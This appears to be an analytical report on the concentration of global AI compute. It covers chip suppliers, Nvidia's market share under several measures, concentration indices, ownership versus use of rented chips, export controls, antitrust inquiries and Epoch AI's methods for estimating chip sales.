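# Concentration of the world's AI compute: who holds it, how well this is known, and what export controls have done to it

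## What AI compute is and how concentration is measured

AI compute is the computing capacity of the chips that companies, universities and governments use to develop and run artificial intelligence. The chips are expensive, very few suppliers make them, and a small number of companies own most of them. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how many AI chips exist and who holds them, put five American companies' share of the world's AI compute at 71 percent at the end of 2025. Such a figure depends on how one adds up different kinds of chips and whom one counts as the holder of each chip.

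### What the chips do

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor specialized for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly huge numbers of multiplications and additions done in parallel. The best-known examples are Nvidia's Blackwell and Hopper GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, one chip at full load draws about as much power as a microwave oven, and a frontier AI project needs tens to hundreds of thousands of them.

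Developers use these chips to train models, do research and serve users. A model is a very large set of numbers, and training adjusts those numbers until the model does its job well, which may keep the chips running for weeks. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, distinguishes two stages of training. Pretraining produces a raw model that can compress the information in text. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant.

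Before the final training run, which produces the released model, researchers test ideas at smaller scales, generate artificial training data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went to final runs. They put the share at 23 percent for MiniMax and 12 percent for Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers. Final runs probably made up a larger share of the computation performed than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

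Inference means running a finished model for its users. Every answer takes computation, so the need for chips grows with the number of users and the length of their tasks. OpenAI, which has around a billion users, split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference and R&D, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Inference compute also affects what a model can do. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that AI agents solved harder tasks when the institute raised the cap on how much compute they could use per task.

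Developers treat compute as a main input because talent cannot fully replace it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the point in an equation that he takes from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Under this equation, doubling compute while labor stays fixed speeds up progress by about 37 percent (2^0.45 ≈ 1.37). The exponents are one modeling choice among several, but compute matters because researchers need it to find out which of their ideas work.

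The compute used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Chips and computing time make up 54 to 62 percent of costs at the few AI companies for which Epoch AI has a breakdown. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

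Compute is also easier to check from outside than talent or ideas. Anthropic made compute allocation one of three indicators in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Wheatley (2026) quotes Anthropic in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

### One chip from designer to user

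An AI chip in Abilene, Texas, at the first site of OpenAI's data center program, Stargate, is the work of several companies. Nvidia designed it and TSMC manufactured it. TSMC is a Taiwanese foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs, and it produces nearly all advanced AI chips. It etches the finest features with machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Samsung, SK Hynix or Micron supplied the high-bandwidth memory, the most expensive component, and TSMC joined the memory and processor in one package.

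The package then goes into a server. Nvidia may sell to a server assembler, and it books the sale when that customer takes delivery, so a chip can appear in sales figures weeks or months before it runs anything. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* warns of this lag because its estimates start from sales revenue.

Oracle owns the chips at Abilene. According to a press report quoted by M.G. Siegler, Oracle was buying about 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips and leasing the computing power to OpenAI. The same report names the developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl Capital as owners of the site. The Decoder reports that Crusoe operates the facility and Oracle leases it for 15 years. OpenAI decides what to run on the chips, and its customers receive the output.

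Several parties could claim to hold this chip. Crusoe runs the building that houses it. Oracle owns it and can look for another tenant when the contract with OpenAI ends. OpenAI uses it, and the United States government has jurisdiction over the site. Epoch AI counts the chip as Oracle's in its ownership figures because it assigns rented compute to the cloud company that provides it.

Contracts can shift large amounts of compute from one company's total to another's. Fortune (2026) reported that Crusoe had planned an expansion in Abilene for Oracle and OpenAI, but OpenAI declined it and Microsoft took it over. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* now lists Microsoft as the owner and likely user of the site's chips.

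### The main kinds of holder

The hyperscalers are the technology companies with the largest fleets of data centers. Epoch AI counts Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. Some sources leave Oracle out, so two estimates of "the hyperscalers' share" may cover different companies. Microsoft, a typical hyperscaler, rents chips to outside customers and also runs its own AI products on them.

Neoclouds are newer, smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. CoreWeave is the largest. Frontier developers, which train the most capable models, may own almost no hardware. Anthropic, for example, has rented most of its compute from Amazon and Google.

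State-backed projects are harder to classify. According to Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in Paris in November 2023 that every country needed to build its own "sovereign AI". Nvidia uses the term for compute projects supported by governments outside the United States. These projects brought in around 15 percent of its AI sales in 2025, but companies, rather than states, appear to own most of them. Humain, which Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched in 2025, is both a company and a state project. A neocloud can also be part of a sovereign AI project, so adding the two categories together can count some chips twice.

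### Adding up unlike chips

A plain count of chips treats an old processor and a new one as equals. The common remedy is the H100-equivalent, or H100e, after a chip that Nvidia released in 2022:

H100e = number of chips × (chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ H100's peak 8-bit operations per second)

Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so one million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e). For chips that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses their 16-bit performance instead.

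The H100e measures a chip's peak performance on one kind of arithmetic. Performance on real work also depends on memory and on the connections between chips, and it can differ widely from what the peak figure suggests. Jason Li of Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for agentic inference, which means running models that carry out tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year when 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Two holders with the same H100e total may therefore differ greatly in their capacity to run agents.

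Figures also differ in whether they measure the stock, which is all the compute in place on a given date, or additions, which are what arrives over a period, usually a year. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a timeline that draws on satellite images, company statements and regulatory filings, puts the site's stock at 255,000 H100e at the end of 2025 and 1,019,000 on November 1, 2026. Additions over those ten months were therefore 764,000 H100e.

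The capacity that chip designers add worldwide each quarter has been doubling about every nine months since 2024. If growth had always run at that pace, about 60 percent of all the capacity ever shipped would be less than a year old. A holder's share of the stock can therefore change quickly. For example, if a company owns 10 of the 100 units in existence and buys 40 of the 100 added the next year, its share of the stock rises from 10 to 25 percent, while its share of that year's additions is 40 percent. A ban on sales affects additions first, because it doesn't remove the chips that buyers already have.

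### Two measures of concentration

The top-five share is the percentage of all compute that the five largest holders have. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared percentage shares of all holders. It ranges from near zero, when there are many tiny holders, to 10,000, when one holder has everything.

Take an invented market of six holders, A to F, with 30, 25, 20, 10, 10 and 5 percent. The top-five share is 95 percent. The HHI is

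30² + 25² + 20² + 10² + 10² + 5² = 900 + 625 + 400 + 100 + 100 + 25 = 2,150

If A instead has 75 percent and the other five companies have 5 percent each, the top-five share is still 95 percent, although one company dominates the market. The HHI rises to 5,750.

The HHI is hard to calculate in practice because it requires every owner's share, and estimates of AI compute usually include a large group of "other" owners. If that group has 30 percent, treating it as one owner adds 900 points to the index, while splitting it among thirty equal owners adds only 30. The top-five share is the same either way, as long as no owner in the group belongs among the top five.

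According to the US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, American competition authorities call a market "highly concentrated" when its HHI exceeds 1,800. For comparison, a market of five equal firms has an HHI of 2,000, and one of six has an HHI of 1,667. The authorities adopted the 1,800 threshold in 1982, raised it in 2010 and have since restored it. They use it to judge mergers between companies that sell competing products. The threshold is a useful reference point for AI compute but has no legal force, since owners keep much of their compute for their own use instead of selling it.

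### Whose compute is it?

To add renting and location to the six-owner example, we can assume that A and B each rent 10 units to a developer that owns no chips. A, B, C and D have their headquarters in one country, E in a second and F in a third. A and B each keep 10 of their units in F's country, and all the other chips are in their owners' home countries.

| Holder counted | Shares (percent) | Top-five share | HHI |
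|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 30, 25, 20, 10, 10, 5 | 95% | 2,150 |
| User | 20, 20, 20, 15, 10, 10, 5 | 85% | 1,650 |
| Host country | 65, 25, 10 | 100% | 4,950 |
| Owner's home country | 85, 10, 5 | 100% | 7,350 |

The chips are the same in each row, but the market is highly concentrated when measured by owner and not when measured by user. Renting can also increase concentration. If the developer rented everything that A and B own, it would have 55 percent of the compute in use, and the HHI by user would be 3,650.

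Counting compute by user is more useful for learning who can train a large model this year, and counting it by owner for learning who could refuse to renew a lease. Use does not always bring control, however. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* points out that when a cloud company runs a developer's model for its own customers, the developer may be unable to switch those chips to research.

Both country counts correspond to powers that states have in law. A state has jurisdiction over what happens on its territory, and Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins expect states that host AI compute to be better placed to impose their rules on AI systems. A state can also claim jurisdiction over its own companies when they act abroad. To see how far such claims might reach, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) compiled data on 775 data center projects outside the United States in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign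 Compute?*. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, but these accounted for 48 percent of the total investment value.

That estimate is rough because the data stop in 2024 and include projects that were still plans, and the researchers could not identify an operator for 36 percent of the value. A legal claim also does not amount to control, which depends on enforcement and on whether the company cooperates. Still, a count by host country alone would assign all of these sites to foreign states and omit the American legal claim to many of them.

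Export controls are government rules that require a license to sell listed goods to certain countries or users. The United States' first compute-related controls on China covered chipmaking equipment and particular companies, and in October 2022 it extended them to advanced AI chips in general. It tightened the rules in 2023, extended them in April 2025 to the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and partly loosened them later that year. A Chinese company that cannot import a chip may still rent one in another country, so the controls can reduce China's share of AI compute by owner and by host country more than its share by user.

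How concentrated is AI compute by each of these measures? And have export controls made it more concentrated, either by leaving fewer states with enough compute to work at the frontier or by shifting more of it to American firms?

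## Nvidia, TSMC and the other suppliers of AI chips

All owners of AI compute buy it through the same narrow supply chain, in which ASML and TSMC have almost no competition at their stages. Chip design has more competitors because Google and Amazon design their own chips. Nvidia still leads chip design by a wide margin, but its share in a single quarter can be measured as anywhere from 43 to 88 percent, depending on what one counts.

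### Machines, wafers, packages and memory

Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses very short-wavelength light to print the smallest features of a chip onto silicon. ASML makes every EUV machine on the market. Its share of all lithography machines is lower, since Nikon and Canon still sell older types.

The next stage is making logic wafers, the silicon discs that foundries cut into processors. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90 percent (range 85 to 95 percent) of the world's capacity for logic wafers at 5 nanometers and below, the generations used for leading AI chips. The 90 percent comes from industry analysts, some of whom may also be counting older 7-nanometer lines. TSMC's own output is easier to check because the company publishes its revenue for each generation. In the last quarter of 2025 it sold $8.01 billion of 3-nanometer wafers, or about 400,000 wafers at an estimated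 $20,000 each.

This figure is TSMC's share of all advanced logic chips, including processors for phones and laptops. Its share of AI chips alone is higher, because Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all use its 3- or 5-nanometer lines for their leading products. Huawei is the main exception, having lost access to TSMC when the United States tightened its export controls.

TSMC does close to 100 percent of the advanced packaging for high-end AI chips, virtually all of which use CoWoS, its method for packaging a processor with its memory. The whole industry therefore depends on TSMC's CoWoS capacity, which analysts put at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. They expected it to reach 90,000 to 110,000 by the end of 2026, a sixfold or sevenfold increase in three years.

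High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the only one of these stages with several large suppliers, namely Micron and the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung. Micron, the smallest of the three in most recent years, has estimated the world market at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. Its own HBM revenue was nearly $2 billion in the quarter that ended in August 2025. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates imply a world market of about $9 billion that quarter, so Micron had a little over a fifth of HBM revenue, and SK Hynix and Samsung had nearly all the rest. The calculation is partly circular, because Epoch AI built its quarterly totals from another firm's estimates of the same market shares.

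### Nvidia's share of one quarter

People often say that Nvidia has 80 or 90 percent of the market. The summary of Longterm Wiki's *Compute & Hardware*, for example, gives "80-90%" without defining the market. The table uses Epoch AI's published estimates for each type of chip to calculate Nvidia's share in several ways for the third quarter of 2025.

| Designer | Chips | H100e | Spending on chips |
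|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1,032,000 | 2,373,000 | $39.5 billion |
| Google (TPU) | 781,000 | 796,000 | $3.6 billion |
| Amazon (Trainium2) | 290,000 | 195,000 | $1.2 billion |
| Huawei | 200,000 | 132,000 | $3.8 billion |
| AMD | 114,000 | 203,000 | $2.1 billion |
| **Nvidia's share** | **43%** | **64%** | **79%** |
| **Nvidia's share without TPU and Trainium** | **77%** | **88%** | **87%** |

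Nvidia sold fewer than half of the chips but almost two-thirds of the computing capacity, because its typical chip was much more powerful than Google's or Amazon's. Its share of spending was higher still, because its customers paid about $16,600 per H100e that quarter, while Google paid about $4,500.

The two prices are not quite comparable, because Nvidia's includes its profit, while Google's is what it pays Broadcom, the chip company that turns Google's designs into finished products and orders them from TSMC. Epoch AI notes that this difference makes TPUs and Trainium look cheaper than they would be to an outside buyer. If Google and Amazon had paid Nvidia's average price per H100e, Nvidia's share of spending would have been about 64 percent instead of 79 percent.

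The H100e column with custom chips included is the best of the six figures for showing who supplies the world's computing capacity. The share without custom chips is useful for the narrower question of how much choice a company has if it wants to buy chips and can't design its own.

Chip design is highly concentrated by all three measures. Including custom chips, the HHI is about 3,100 by number of chips, 4,600 by H100e and 6,400 by spending, all far above the American authorities' threshold of 1,800. These figures leave out a few small designers. Meta and Microsoft also have their own chips, but Epoch AI estimates that they make far fewer than Google and Amazon.

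Published shares also differ because the estimates behind them change. The Trainium row uses a correction from March 2026, when Epoch AI cut its estimate of all Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after new disclosures from Amazon. Dividing Epoch AI's later spending figure for the quarter by a price of about $4,000 a chip gives 290,000 chips. With the earlier estimate of 575,000, Nvidia's share would have been 38 percent by chips and 61 percent by H100e. In January 2026, Epoch AI had raised its estimate of TPU computing capacity by 36 percent but the number of TPUs by only 5 percent, because it concluded that Google had moved to newer models sooner.

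Further revisions to Epoch AI's estimates are likely, because no designer publishes full sales by model and Epoch has to work backward from revenue and estimated prices. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) describes the method. For Nvidia, Epoch uses executives' comments to divide the company's reported revenue from AI computing hardware among chip models, then divides each model's share by its estimated price. For TPUs it starts from Broadcom's revenue, and for Huawei it combines other analysts' estimates. The 90 percent interval for the TPU v6e, Google's main chip in the quarter, runs from 563,000 to 921,000 units.

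A third source of disagreement is what "revenue" includes. Nvidia's data center revenue in the first three quarters of its 2026 fiscal year was $131.4 billion, of which $111.0 billion came from computing products and the rest from networking equipment. Comparing the total with rivals' sales of chips alone overstates Nvidia's share.

More recent figures point to a similar lead. Nvidia received 80 percent of spending on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025. For the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, it reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion. Broadcom, which makes custom chips for Google and other companies, forecast $21.7 billion of AI chip revenue for roughly the same period, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. Both totals include networking products. Nvidia's revenue was about five times the forecast for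 Broadcom, the main supplier of custom chips.

### What a dominant supplier can decide

First, Nvidia has power over prices. Its gross margin in the latest quarter was 74.8 percent, so a product that cost it $1,000 to make sold for about $4,000. You et al. estimate that the B200, one of its main chips in 2025, cost around $6,000 to produce and sold for $30,000 to $40,000 when sold on its own. Broadcom's margin on TPUs is probably nearer 60 percent, so Google would pay about $2,500 for a chip that cost $1,000 to make. The few companies that can fund their own chip design therefore save a good deal of money.

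When chips are scarce, Nvidia also decides who gets them. A supplier that charges less than the price at which demand would match supply has more orders than it can fill, so it can choose which buyers to serve first. Early access matters most for the newest chips, since a cloud company that has them can attract customers whose usual provider is still waiting. Nvidia's latest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, is already shipping to Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and also to two much smaller neoclouds, CoreWeave and Nebius, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The list doesn't show how many systems each received, so it doesn't prove favoritism, but it does show that a neocloud can get the newest hardware at about the same time as a hyperscaler if Nvidia wants it to.

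Nvidia can also hold chips back. According to a Reuters report that Epoch AI cites, Nvidia had roughly 700,000 H200 chips in stock at the end of 2025, probably to sell to Chinese customers once the US government approved the exports. Measured in H100 equivalents, this stock equaled more than a quarter of what Nvidia sold in the third quarter of 2025. Buyers elsewhere might have bought at least some of these chips.

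Nvidia competes with other customers for capacity at TSMC and the memory makers, and it uses its size to reserve supply in advance. Its supply commitments, or promises to buy from suppliers, rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the latest reports. At the latest quarter's cost of sales, about $29 billion, that would cover more than three years of production, though Nvidia is growing fast and will probably use up the commitments sooner. A rival that wants more wafers, packaging or memory has to find capacity that Nvidia hasn't already reserved.

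### Why Nvidia supports neoclouds

Nvidia's largest customers are also its most dangerous competitors. Google and Amazon can shift work to their own chips, and Microsoft and Meta are trying to do the same. If these companies were the only buyers, they could bargain down Nvidia's prices by threatening to switch. Neoclouds don't design their own chips, so selling to them makes Nvidia less dependent on a few large buyers.

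This gives Nvidia a reason to help neoclouds grow. It buys shares in them, including in CoreWeave, and rents back some of the chips it has sold. Nvidia's own cloud service runs mostly on these rented chips, according to You et al. In September 2025 Nvidia also agreed to buy, through April 2032, any capacity that CoreWeave couldn't sell to other customers, under an order with an initial value of $6.3 billion. Such a promise makes CoreWeave a safer borrower, and CoreWeave uses much of what it borrows to buy more Nvidia chips.

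Nvidia's sales have become less dependent on the largest buyers. In the latest quarter, hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of its data center revenue, and a second category, "AI Clouds, Industrial and Enterprise", accounted for $47.5 billion, up 195 percent from a year earlier. Over the same year, hyperscalers' share of data center revenue fell from about 69 percent, a figure calculated from the growth rates, to 56 percent. Neoclouds explain only part of the change, because the second category also includes industrial companies and other businesses that buy chips for their own use.

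When Nvidia invests in new cloud companies (neoclouds) or guarantees their sales, it helps create more owners of compute, which lowers concentration among them. It also makes the neoclouds depend on Nvidia for hardware and sometimes for money. Demand for chips becomes harder to judge, because neoclouds place some orders only when Nvidia takes on part of the risk.

Broadcom has also started to help its customers with finance. It has worked with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to enable more than 20 gigawatts of computing infrastructure for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. The first part, worth $35 billion, closed in June 2026 and covers one gigawatt for Anthropic. AI developers need so much hardware so far ahead of their revenue that a chip supplier may lose orders if it can't help with finance.

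### Are custom chips eroding Nvidia's position?

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia received between 78 and 81 percent of all spending on AI chips in every quarter of 2024 and 2025, so there was little sign that custom chips were eroding its share. Amazon's Trainium2 rose only from 2.0 percent of spending in the first quarter of 2025 to 2.2 percent in the last. But spending is a poor measure of this because custom chips are so cheap for their owners. Nvidia's share of computing power, measured in H100 equivalents, probably fell from around 67 percent in early 2024 to 64 percent in the third quarter of 2025.

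The best evidence for 2026 is on TPUs. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with a combined capacity of 2 million H100e. The number of chips was almost the same as a year earlier, but their capacity was 2.5 times as high because Google had moved to more powerful models. The whole industry's sales of computing capacity have also grown by an average factor of 2.5 a year since 2024. If that trend continued, TPUs made up about the same share of new capacity at the end of the year as at the start, roughly a fifth.

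TPUs did not hold that share all year. Broadcom's shipments doubled between the second and third quarters, so second-quarter shipments were only about 1 million H100e, little more than in the third quarter of 2025. TPUs probably lost ground to other chips by mid-2026 and then recovered it in three months. Another quarter like the last would be real evidence of erosion.

Nvidia's data center revenue rose 2.1-fold over the year, which doesn't show whether its capacity kept pace with the TPUs' 2.5-fold growth. To match that growth, Nvidia needed to deliver about 19 percent more capacity per dollar. The B300, which became its best-selling chip in late 2025, costs more than the B200 it replaced and performs no more 8-bit operations per second. The improvement would have had to come from the new Rubin chips, and how much they added depends on how many Nvidia delivered before the quarter ended.

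The stronger case that Nvidia's position is eroding rests on orders for the next few years. Until recently Google kept TPUs for itself and its cloud customers. In 2025 it decided to sell complete TPU systems to other companies, and SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reported that Anthropic would be one of the first large buyers, with demand for at least 1 million TPUs. Google and Anthropic confirmed the deal that October. By September 2026 Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, was telling investors that shipments of Ironwood, Google's name for its TPUv7, were increasing for Anthropic.

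Tan listed further commitments in June 2026, which MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* records:

- Anthropic will get access to another 5 gigawatts of TPU computing, beginning in 2027.
- OpenAI has a contract for 1.3 gigawatts of its own chips in 2027, part of a plan for 10 gigawatts by 2029.
- Meta expects to deploy 3 gigawatts of its own chips through the end of 2028 and has placed a first order for 1 gigawatt.
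- Two other customers have placed orders worth $6 billion in total.

Tan sells these chips, and plans for 2028 can change. Still, Meta's first order and the $6 billion are purchase orders, which are harder to abandon than announced plans. If Broadcom delivers most of the planned chips, Nvidia will face far more competition by 2028 than now.

Much of that competition depends on Anthropic, which is by far the largest user of Trainium and the buyer behind the largest known outside orders for TPUs. If Anthropic ran short of money or moved its work back to Nvidia, both main alternatives would lose their biggest outside customer. Some large buyers have no in-house alternative. Oracle designs no AI chips and builds its data centers with Nvidia and AMD products, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*.

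Google's sales of TPUs to other companies also affect how Nvidia's share should be measured. Analysts had reason to exclude TPUs from the market when nobody could buy them. Now that Anthropic can, a figure that excludes all custom chips no longer describes what a large buyer can choose from. Small buyers are in a different position, because Google has so far sold TPUs to companies that place enormous orders.

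A large shift to custom chips would not reduce the industry's dependence on TSMC. TPUs and Trainium chips come from the same TSMC lines as Nvidia's, go through the same packaging process and use memory from the same three suppliers. If Google doubles its orders while TSMC's capacity stays fixed, some other customer gets fewer chips. A buyer that moves from Nvidia to a custom chip avoids Nvidia's prices, but an earthquake or a blockade in Taiwan would still stop its supply. Broadcom is also becoming more important, since Google, OpenAI and Meta all use it to bring their designs to production.

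### The antitrust inquiries

Competition authorities in four jurisdictions have looked into Nvidia's conduct. None of them had imposed a fine by the end of 2025.

- **France.** Officials from the competition authority carried out a raid in the graphics card sector in September 2023, and press reports identified the company as Nvidia. Reuters reported in 2024 that the authority was preparing charges.
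- **United States.** In 2024 the press reported that the Department of Justice was examining whether Nvidia made it harder for customers to switch to other suppliers and penalized those that didn't buy only its chips. Nvidia denied a report that it had received a subpoena.
- **European Union.** In late 2024 the European Commission asked Nvidia's customers and rivals whether it tied sales of its chips to sales of its networking equipment. This was an informal inquiry rather than a formal case.
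- **China.** The market regulator opened an investigation in December 2024 into Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment, which it had approved in 2020 with conditions. In September 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the country's antimonopoly law, and it continued the investigation.

Nvidia says that it wins on merit, that customers can choose whatever product suits them best, and that it complies with the law. The first claim is plausible, since buyers with alternatives keep ordering its chips. Google, for example, is among the first cloud providers to receive Vera Rubin. But a company can win its position on merit and still abuse it, and cases under both American and European law depend on how a dominant company treats its customers and rivals. The Chinese case is also hard to separate from the dispute over export controls, because the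 American and Chinese governments have each used trade in chips to put pressure on the other.

Any case that decides whether Nvidia is dominant will first have to define the market. Nvidia had 64 percent of the computing capacity sold in the third quarter of 2025 if custom chips are included, and 88 percent if they are not. Nvidia has good reason to argue for the wider market, and Google's sales to outside buyers make that argument stronger than it was a year ago.

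## Counting the world's AI chips

Most published figures for the world's AI compute are based on Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the designers it covers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e) by the end of 2025, more than half of them in that year. Not all of the chips sold were running, and H100e is an imperfect measure of what they could do.

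### From revenue to computing capacity

Epoch estimates each designer's sales separately and adds up the results. Its estimate for Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2025 shows the steps:

1. Find the revenue. Broadcom earned almost exactly $20 billion from AI chips and networking in its 2025 fiscal year. Custom chips made up about 65 percent of that, or $13 billion, and analysts attribute some 90 percent of the $13 billion to Google. That puts Google's TPU spending at about $12 billion for the year. The third quarter's part was $3.56 billion.
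2. Estimate the mix of models. Epoch's figures for the quarter imply that 93.4 percent of the chips were TPU v6e and 6.6 percent were the newer v7.
3. Estimate a price for each model. Epoch adds up the costs of the processor, memory, packaging and smaller parts, then adds Broadcom's profit. This gives about $4,060 for a v6e and $11,740 for a v7, so the average TPU in this mix cost about $4,560.
4. Divide spending by the average price: $3.56 billion ÷ $4,560 ≈ 781,000 chips.
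5. Convert to H100e. A v6e counts as 0.93 and a v7 as 2.33, so the total is 677,000 + 119,000 = 796,000 H100e.

Most of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI gives each one a range and runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value from every range and calculates the number of chips. The median result is the estimate, and the middle 90 percent of results is the interval. For the v6e, the interval is 563,000 to 921,000 chips, and price alone could account for most of its width. Google spent $2.96 billion on the v6e, which would buy 871,000 chips at $3,400 each, the low end of the price range, or 592,000 at $5,000 each, the high end.

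A mistake about the mix of TPU models has a large effect on estimated computing capacity only if the models differ widely in price per H100e. If 15 percent of the quarter's TPUs had been v7s, the same spending would have bought 12 percent fewer chips but only 2 percent less computing capacity, because Google paid a similar price per H100e for the v7 and the v6e. The older v5e cost about three times as much per H100e as the v6e. That difference is why the January 2026 revision in Epoch AI's *Changelog* raised TPU capacity much more than the number of chips.

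Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI estimates their total capacity at 2 million H100e, or 2.5 H100e per chip, up from 1.0 a year earlier. A v7 has a capacity of slightly less than 2.5 H100e, so nearly all the chips must have been v7s or newer. In the second quarter, Broadcom shipped about 485,000 chips with a total capacity of 1 million H100e, which would fit a mix of roughly four-fifths v7 and one-fifth v6e.

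As a rough check, the same steps can start from Broadcom's forecast of $21.7 billion in AI revenue for August to October 2026. If custom chips still made up 65 percent of that, they brought in $14.1 billion. The bank HSBC expected Google to account for 78 percent of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue in 2026. Google's share may have been higher in this quarter, because Broadcom's large orders from OpenAI, Meta and two other customers start shipping only in late 2026 or 2027, according to MarketBeat's transcript of Broadcom's June earnings call. At $12,000 a chip, Google's share would pay for between 0.9 and 1.2 million TPUs.

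This is more than Epoch's 800,000. Some of the gap is probably because the forecast covers a slightly later period and shipments were growing fast. Chips newer than the v7 may also cost more than $12,000. But the range shows how much the estimate depends on the split of Broadcom's revenue between customers, which Broadcom does not publish.

### Checking the estimates against company statements

The best check on Epoch AI's estimates comes from Nvidia. Jensen Huang said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China through October 2025. His slide showed 6 million Blackwells because it counted the two pieces of silicon in each package separately. Epoch estimates 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. A Blackwell counts as about 2.5 H100e, so Epoch's lower Blackwell figure outweighs its higher Hopper figure. If Huang's figures are right,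 Epoch's total was about 0.9 million H100e too low, or roughly 5 percent of all the compute sold by then.

The close match for Hopper is weaker evidence than it seems. In January 2026 Epoch AI found a bug that had made its code use higher Nvidia prices than intended. Fixing the bug raised the estimate above the number of Hoppers Nvidia appeared to have sold, so Epoch raised its price assumptions, which brought the estimate back almost to where it had started. This was a sensible use of Nvidia's statement, but the statement is no longer an independent check on the Hopper estimate.

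Huawei's figures are harder to check. For 2025, Epoch AI estimates about 200,000 of the older Ascend 910B chips and 600,000 of the newer 910C, which together equal 530,000 H100e, with a 90 percent interval of 450,000 to 620,000. The research firm Bernstein estimated 350,000 of each, or about 390,000 H100e, which is below that interval. The US Commerce Department gave a total of only 200,000 chips, although it may have counted only those made entirely in China. Epoch relied on SemiAnalysis's estimate because it was much more detailed than the others. That is reasonable, but a reader who trusts Bernstein as much as SemiAnalysis would need a wider interval.

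A Monte Carlo simulation reflects only the uncertainties its designers put into it. If they rely on the wrong analyst or misread a disclosure, the interval will be in the wrong place, however many times the simulation runs. Given the known errors, the world total could easily be 10 or 15 percent too high or too low.

### The world total and its growth

Epoch AI's first published total, in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, was more than 15 million H100e. Those chips would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's average power consumption, not counting the rest of the servers and the buildings. The later figure of 20 million is higher mainly because it covers more time. The first total used Nvidia's results only up to October 2025, and a chart by Voronoi, a data graphics site, implies that designers sold about 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of that year.

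A rough projection puts cumulative sales at about 42 million H100e by the end of September 2026. It assumes that quarterly sales grew from 4.5 million H100e at a rate of 2.5 times a year, so that designers sold about 22 million in the first three quarters of 2026. Applying Jason Li's estimate of 2.6-fold annual growth in 8-bit compute to the roughly 16 million sold by September 2025 gives the same figure. The two calculations are not independent, because both start from Epoch's sales data.

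Epoch has published two growth rates, 3.3 times a year since 2022 and 2.5 times a year since 2024. It is easy to take the higher rate for the growth of the stock, because Epoch AI describes it as growth in "total available computing capacity". In fact it fitted both trends to quarterly sales, so both describe additions. The rates differ because one of them includes 2023, when demand surged after the release of ChatGPT. Nvidia and Google, the only designers with data going back to 2022, show the slowdown clearly:

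| Quarter | Nvidia and Google sales (H100e) | Growth over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2022 | 91,000 | |
| Q4 2023 | 534,000 | 5.9 times |
| Q4 2024 | 1,521,000 | 2.9 times |
| Q4 2025 | 3,936,000 | 2.6 times |

The 3.3 also has a wide 90 percent interval, from 2.7 to 4.1. For a forecast, 2.5 is the better starting point, because nothing suggests that the surge of 2023 will repeat. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI found the slowdown was not statistically significant. The slowdown may also reflect a pause between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026.

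The stock does grow at a different speed from the additions, for a reason that is simple arithmetic:

growth of the stock = 1 + (additions during the year ÷ stock at the start)

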